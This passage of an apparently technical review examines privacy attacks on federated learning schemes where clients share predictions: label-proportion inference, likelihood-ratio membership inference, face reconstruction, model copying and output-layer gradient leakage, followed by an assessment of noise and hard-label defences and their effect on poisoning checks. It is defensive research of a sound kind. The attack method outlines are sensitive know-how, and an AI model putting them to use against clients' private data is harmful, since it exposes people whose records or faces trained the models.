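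Shi and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_m \hat p_m \ln(\hat p_m/p_m)$, where $\hat p_m$ is the estimated share of class $m$ and $p_m$ is its true share. On CIFAR10 with DS-FL and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.66 for randomly generated proportions. For example, if the true shares of two classes are 80% and 20%, an estimate of 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.10, and an estimate of 27% and 73% has a divergence of about 0.65.

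Random proportions are a weak baseline, because a server with no information could do better by guessing equal shares. If clients' proportions follow the Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 1, that guess has an expected divergence of about 0.53, so the attack is still far better. At a parameter of 10, where clients are similar, guessing equal shares gives about 0.05, and the attack only improves this to 0.01.

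The server learns more from the attack when clients' data are unevenly distributed, although the estimates are less accurate. With very uneven data (a parameter of 0.1), the attack's error was 0.11, against 1.93 for random proportions, and these clients have the most distinctive proportions. Shi and colleagues conclude instead that the attack works best when data are evenly distributed, because the estimates are then closer to the truth.

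FedMD leaked somewhat less, with a divergence of 0.17 at a parameter of 1. Its clients first train on the labelled public images, so they fit their private images less closely. This advantage disappeared when the public images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

### Whether an example was in the training data

Shi and colleagues also adapted the likelihood-ratio attack, a strong form of membership inference. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to an example's correct label. The attacker converts it to a score,

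$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and compares the client's score with those of reference models that never trained on the example. If the reference scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker computes

$$\lambda = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\phi-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the reference models are unsure about an image, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, while the client's model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Then $\phi$ is 2.94 and $\lambda$ is 0.998, so the client has probably trained on the image.

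An attacker would normally train the reference models on data like the target client's, but the server has no such data. In the first version of the attack, Co-op LiRA, the server instead uses other clients' models as the reference models. It estimates each client's label proportions and keeps the models of clients whose proportions are close to the target's.

Distillation-based LiRA works even if no other client is similar to the target. The server trains 32 student models to imitate the target client's predictions, each on a random 80% of the public examples. The students learn the client's general behaviour but are not trained on its private data, so they tend to be less confident than the client on examples from its training set.

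The next table shows the share of training examples that each attack identified on DS-FL while wrongly flagging 1% of other examples. Random guessing would identify 1%. The columns for the distillation-based attack give the Dirichlet parameter.

| Dataset | Co-op, 10 | Distillation, 10 | Distillation, 1 | Distillation, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 22.0% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 11.2% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
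| Purchase, 10 classes | 4.1% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The attack is a serious threat on CIFAR10 but hardly better than guessing on FashionMNIST. If the server tests 1,000 CIFAR10 training examples and 1,000 others, it correctly flags 358 and wrongly flags ten. But if only one candidate in 100 is a training example, it flags about 36 correctly and 99 wrongly among 10,000 candidates, so most of the examples it flags were not used in training.

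The figures come from the first round, after each client had made 20 passes over its private data. Each client had about 4,000 CIFAR10 images, and a model trained on them alone reached 55% accuracy on new images, so these models had probably memorised much of their training data. In a separate test, reducing the passes per round from six to two cut the success rate from 15.4% to 8.1%. The distillation-based attack also weakened over later rounds, while Co-op LiRA stayed about as effective.

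Cronus leaked slightly less than DS-FL, at 32.7% on CIFAR10 with similar clients. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Cronus clients sending probabilities instead of raw scores. That can hardly be the reason, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the raw scores up to a constant that does not affect the prediction. An operator should not count on this difference for protection.

### A server that chooses the questions

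Both membership attacks need the client's prediction for the example being tested, so the server adds that example to the public dataset. Shi and colleagues still call the server honest but curious, because these protocols let it choose the public examples.

This stretches the term, because the server changes what clients compute to learn about particular people. The label attack fits the usual definition better, because a balanced set of public examples is also useful for training. Clients could prevent the server from adding examples by agreeing on the public dataset before training starts. The server must also already have the record it is checking, so it could test whether a known scan came from a certain hospital but could not discover an unknown scan.

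A client might withhold its predictions on public examples that are also in its private data. Shi and colleagues tested two ways for the server to get around this. In one, the server trains a copy of the client's model on the remaining predictions and queries the copy. In the other, it queries the client with slightly altered versions of the example. Co-op LiRA then identified only 4.5% and 4.2% of training examples, compared with 20% to 22% when clients returned every prediction.

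If a client declines to answer exactly when an example is in its training data, the server can infer from each refusal that the example is in that data. To prevent this, the client would also have to decline to answer for many other examples chosen at random.

### Faces from pairs of predictions

*Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) reconstructed faces from predictions. The clients in its experiments trained face recognition models, in which each class is one person. The public dataset contained altered photographs of the targets, such as masked, blurred or much younger faces, and clear photographs of other people. The attack has three steps.

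1. The server trains its own model on the public photographs.
2. It trains an inversion network, which receives the client's and the server's predictions for a public photograph and tries to reproduce the photograph.
3. It gives the inversion network the pair of predictions it would expect for a private photograph of the target.

The third step relies on a gap in confidence. The client should identify the people in the private photographs with high confidence and the server with low confidence, because only the client has trained on those photographs. With 1,000 people, the formula that Takahashi and colleagues derive sets the client's probability for the target to 100% and the server's to 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for each other person. Using both predictions instead of the client's alone raised the success rate against FedMD by 5 to 15 percentage points.

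The inversion network can reconstruct an image of a person even if it was never given a clear one, probably because the client's model assigns the target a slightly higher probability when a stranger resembles them. Amplifying these small probabilities preserved distinctive features but made the images noisier, which fits this explanation.

Takahashi and colleagues also attacked federated averaging with gradient inversion, using the same datasets and measure of success. An attack succeeds if the result resembles the average of the target's private photographs more than any other person's average. The table gives success rates with ten clients. FedGEMS is a variant of FedMD with a larger model at the server.

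| Photographs | Federated averaging | FedMD | FedGEMS | DS-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (public photos blurred) | 95.0% | 70.0% | 16.5% | 48.5% |
| LAG (public photos younger) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 39.0% | 15.0% |
| LFW (public photos masked) | 85.5% | 76.5% | 64.5% | 17.5% |

Full updates leak more in every case, but the attack on FedMD still succeeds for most people. The attack on federated averaging, however, assumed that the server knows how many people appear in each client's photographs.

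These figures exclude an extra step in which the server uses image software to unmask, age or sharpen the public photographs, then pulls its reconstructions towards the edited images. That step makes the attack look more powerful than it is, because a server with such photographs would learn more from the software than from the client's predictions. With masked faces and FedMD, the software's output had a similarity of 0.92 to the private photographs, where 1 means identical, while the reconstructions in the main results scored 0.48.

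The attack also recovers a likeness of each class rather than an exact photograph, as Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge. This is a clear breach of privacy when each class is one person, but an average scan for a class such as "pneumonia" reveals little about any one patient.

### Copying the client's model

The server can also use the predictions to train a copy of a client's model. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, call their version AdaMSA. Their server cannot choose the public examples and does not know the client's architecture. It trains a network of its own to reproduce a weighted average of the client's predictions from the last four rounds:

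$$\hat Y^{\,T} = \frac{\sum_{t=T-3}^{T} t\,Y^t}{\sum_{t=T-3}^{T} t}.$$

In round 30, the weights range only from 24% to 26%, so this is almost a plain average. Using four rounds instead of one improved the copy's accuracy by about two percentage points.

The clients trained on SVHN. When the public images also came from SVHN, a client's model reached 71.1% accuracy and the copy 71.3%. With unrelated CIFAR10 images as public data, the client's model reached 53.6% and the copy 53.8%. The attack therefore still worked with unrelated public data, although the model it copied was much less accurate. A small network also matched a client that used the larger AlexNet architecture.

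The copy's accuracy alone does not show how much private information it contains. DS-FL gives the server a trained model by design, so the server having an accurate model is not always a breach. Wan and colleagues argue that the copy could help with membership inference or gradient-based attacks, but they do not test this.

The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that a copy of the client's model would help the server only a little in finding training examples. Their student models were useful as references because they had not memorised the client's training data as the client's own model had. When the server queried a copy instead of the client's model, it found less than a quarter as many training examples. The greater risk may be commercial, for instance if a bank does not want others to have its credit model.

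Wan and colleagues also prove a bound on the privacy risk. It limits the difference between a model's error on the public data and its error on the private data, and shrinks to zero as the two datasets become the same. But the bound holds for any model and does not depend on what clients send, so it is of little use for estimating how much their predictions leak.

### What a shared output layer reveals

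A client that shares its output layer sends parameters, so the server can again compute gradients for that layer. The bias, a number that the layer adds to each class's score, is especially revealing. For class $c$, its gradient over a batch is

$$g_c = \bar p_c - q_c ,$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the model's average probability for the class and $q_c$ is the share of the batch with that label. Suppose the batch is one picture of a cat, and the model gives "cat" 0.2, "dog" 0.7 and "bird" 0.1. The gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the only negative one belongs to the true label. In a larger batch, a negative value still proves that the class is present, but a class can also be present and have a positive value.

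Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this on a client with five sketches from five different classes. The client took one training step and sent its last layer. The server chose the five most negative values and found four of the five labels, whereas random choice would find 2.5 on average. It missed "line" because the model assigned a very high probability to "line" for a sketch of a triangle. A second rule, which also uses the size of each class's weight gradient, found all five. But it worked only within a narrow range of settings, and a real server would have to choose the setting without knowing the labels.

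The server recovered the sketches themselves very poorly. The reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.13 to the originals, compared with 0.06 when Perifanis and Pavlidis paired them with the wrong sketches. A blank image would have had a lower pixel error. The last layer receives only 1,280 features of each image, and many different sketches of a triangle have nearly the same features.

Takahashi and colleagues show that, for a single example, the server can recover those features exactly by dividing the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The same calculation recovers an image from a network's first layer. The researchers conclude that the last layer's gradient contains at least as much information about an example as the model's output for it. However, this conclusion does not directly compare the two ways of sharing, because clients in FedMD send outputs for public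 examples, not private ones.

Averaging gave better protection. When the server saw only the average update of five or ten clients, it assigned 75% of the labels correctly, less than the 80% it would have achieved by guessing equal numbers for every class. It still avoided the two classes that no client had. Secure aggregation could therefore be useful even when clients send just one layer.

All these tests used a single step of plain gradient descent. In ordinary training, clients take many steps with the Adam optimiser, so the update is no longer a multiple of the gradient. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not measure how much such an update reveals, and they did not attack full updates for comparison.

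### Membership inference on predictions and full updates

*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared FedMD with federated averaging in one set-up with ten clients. The attacker had to distinguish 5,000 training examples from 5,000 others, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 65.5% of the time against federated averaging and 51.8% against FedMD. But FedMD was much less accurate on the actual task, at 47.5% compared with 66.8% for federated averaging.

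The 51.8% figure may understate the risk. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10 with similar clients, distillation-based LiRA was right 70% of the time against FedMD and 82% against DS-FL. The clients used a larger network and probably memorised more, but the attack was also better designed. An equally strong attack might also do better against federated averaging, so the size of the privacy advantage is uncertain.

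Label proportions may be about as exposed when clients share predictions as when they share full updates. Shi and colleagues conclude that predictions leak less, after comparing their label attack with an earlier one on full updates that reached a divergence of 0.01. But their own CIFAR10 results also include divergences of 0.01, and the two attacks were tested in different experiments.

### Noise during training

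Clients can protect their training data with differential privacy. A method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. In DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, a client limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise before updating its model. The guarantee then covers everything the client does with the model, including any number of predictions.

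The next table shows how this affected DS-FL in the second round when Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10 with similar clients. The membership column gives Co-op LiRA's success at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Noise level | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Training examples identified | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 59.1% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
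| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.10 |

Even a little noise stopped most of the membership attack, but it lowered accuracy by ten points. Clients that trained alone without noise reached 54.6% accuracy, so at this stage they would have done better not to collaborate. Chang and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy left models less accurate than separate training.

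The formal guarantee gives essentially no protection at these settings, since an $\varepsilon$ of 231 allows probabilities to change by a factor of about $10^{100}$, so the table shows only resistance to one particular attack. The noisy label estimates are worse than a guess of equal shares, at about 0.05. But that may not hold for clients with very uneven data, because differential privacy hides single examples, not the make-up of a whole dataset.

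Shao and colleagues added much less noise, and their results do not favour sharing predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | Membership attack | Accuracy with noise | Membership attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 66.8% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Federated averaging, 4-bit updates | 58.8% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| FedMD | 47.5% | 51.8% | 38.9% | 50.8% |

Federated averaging with noise resisted the attack about as well as FedMD without noise, and it was almost 14 points more accurate. Randomly cropping the training images worked even better. It reduced the attack's success against federated averaging to 53.5% and raised the model's accuracy to 73.2%, presumably because the model memorised less. At least against this attack, a group mainly concerned about membership inference could keep sharing full updates and protect them during training.

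### Noise on predictions and hard labels

A client can instead train normally and add noise to its predictions, but it makes thousands of predictions, and each one adds to the privacy loss. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 5,000 predictions at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each give a total of 50 in every round. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with the number of predictions.

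Wan and colleagues added Gaussian or Laplace noise to clients' scores in the SVHN test. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to about 65.5%, but the noise harmed the attacking server about as much as the client, and the server's copy did as well as the client or better.

A hard label is the single most likely class, without its probability. It omits the small probabilities that the face attack appears to need and the confidence scores that LiRA uses, but it still shows whether the client classified an image correctly. Suppose a client correctly classifies all its training images and 55% of other images, which is about the accuracy of the separately trained CIFAR10 models. A server that calls every correctly classified image a training example will be right about 73% of the time in a balanced test. It could not be confident that any particular image was a training example, because it would also flag 55%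 of the images that the client had never seen.

Hard labels also discard information that helps clients learn. Chang and colleagues note that soft labels show how classes relate to one another and help models converge faster. None of the experiments described here measured this loss in federated learning.

Clients can make hard labels differentially private through randomised response, in which they sometimes report a random class. With ten classes and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per answer, a client would report its real answer 23% of the time and each of the other classes 8.5% of the time. The server could still identify the most common answer from thousands of phones, but not reliably from ten hospitals. PATE instead adds noise once, to the total vote. This needs less noise but requires someone trustworthy to count the votes. Shao and colleagues describe a system that uses encryption so that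 the server sees only the noisy total.

### FedLP and its weaknesses

Wan and colleagues propose FedLP, which tries to add noise where it will most hinder a model trained to copy the client's. In each round, the client draws one random number $Z$. For every class, it calculates how much adding $Z$ to that class's score would change the gradient of a model learning from the client's predictions. It then adds $Z$ to the score of the class with the largest effect, on all public examples.

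The FedLP paper reports a better balance of accuracy and protection than ordinary noise gives. In one setting, clients lost about eight percentage points less accuracy for equally good protection. But in the SVHN test, reducing the accuracy of the server's copy to 61% also reduced the accuracy of the client's own model by 12 points, to 59%, leaving it less accurate than the copy.

A server that knows about FedLP could probably also remove the noise. Because $Z$ is the same for every example, the scores of one class rise or fall together. If a class's average score over 10,000 examples suddenly rises by 2 while the others stay the same, the server can subtract 2. The paper's theorems cover how much the noise changes gradients and predictions, but they do not guarantee differential privacy.

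### How these protections weaken the check for poisoning

Defences such as Cronus and ExpGuard look for clients whose predictions differ from the rest, and protecting predictions can hide those differences. Suppose six hospitals give a difficult scan a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, four give it 0.4, and an attacker sends 0. The attacker stands out, but if everyone sends hard labels instead, the attacker and four honest hospitals all send "no".

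Noise has a similar effect. If honest predictions normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and clients add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is about 0.21. An attacker that adds no noise can then shift its prediction on any one example roughly four times as far before the prediction looks unusual. Independent noise partly averages out over thousands of examples, so it should weaken ExpGuard, which adds up evidence across examples, less than it weakens Cronus.

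FedLP's noise shifts the same class on every example, so it would not average out. An honest client that uses it would look persistently biased and could lose its influence under ExpGuard. FedLP also chooses the change that most disrupts a model learning from the predictions, which is close to what a poisoning client tries to do. The other clients learn from the same predictions, so the noise could disrupt their models as well as the server's copy.

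Secure aggregation would stop the attacks described here from singling out a client, because they all use that client's own predictions. But it would also rule out ExpGuard and Cronus's filter, and the server could no longer simply check that every probability lies between 0 and 1, so clients would have to prove this for each value. Limiting the overall length of each client's table, treated as a vector, would not be enough. A table of 10,000 completely certain predictions has a length of 100, so an attacker could stay within the limit by sending 100 for one class of one example and zeros everywhere else. Among 100 clients, this would raise the class's mean by 1 and decide the label.

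Defences applied during training interfere less with these checks, because clients still send exact predictions that the server can compare. DP-SGD may weaken honest clients' models and so make their predictions disagree more. Random cropping is less likely to do this, since it slightly improved FedMD's accuracy in Shao and colleagues' tests.
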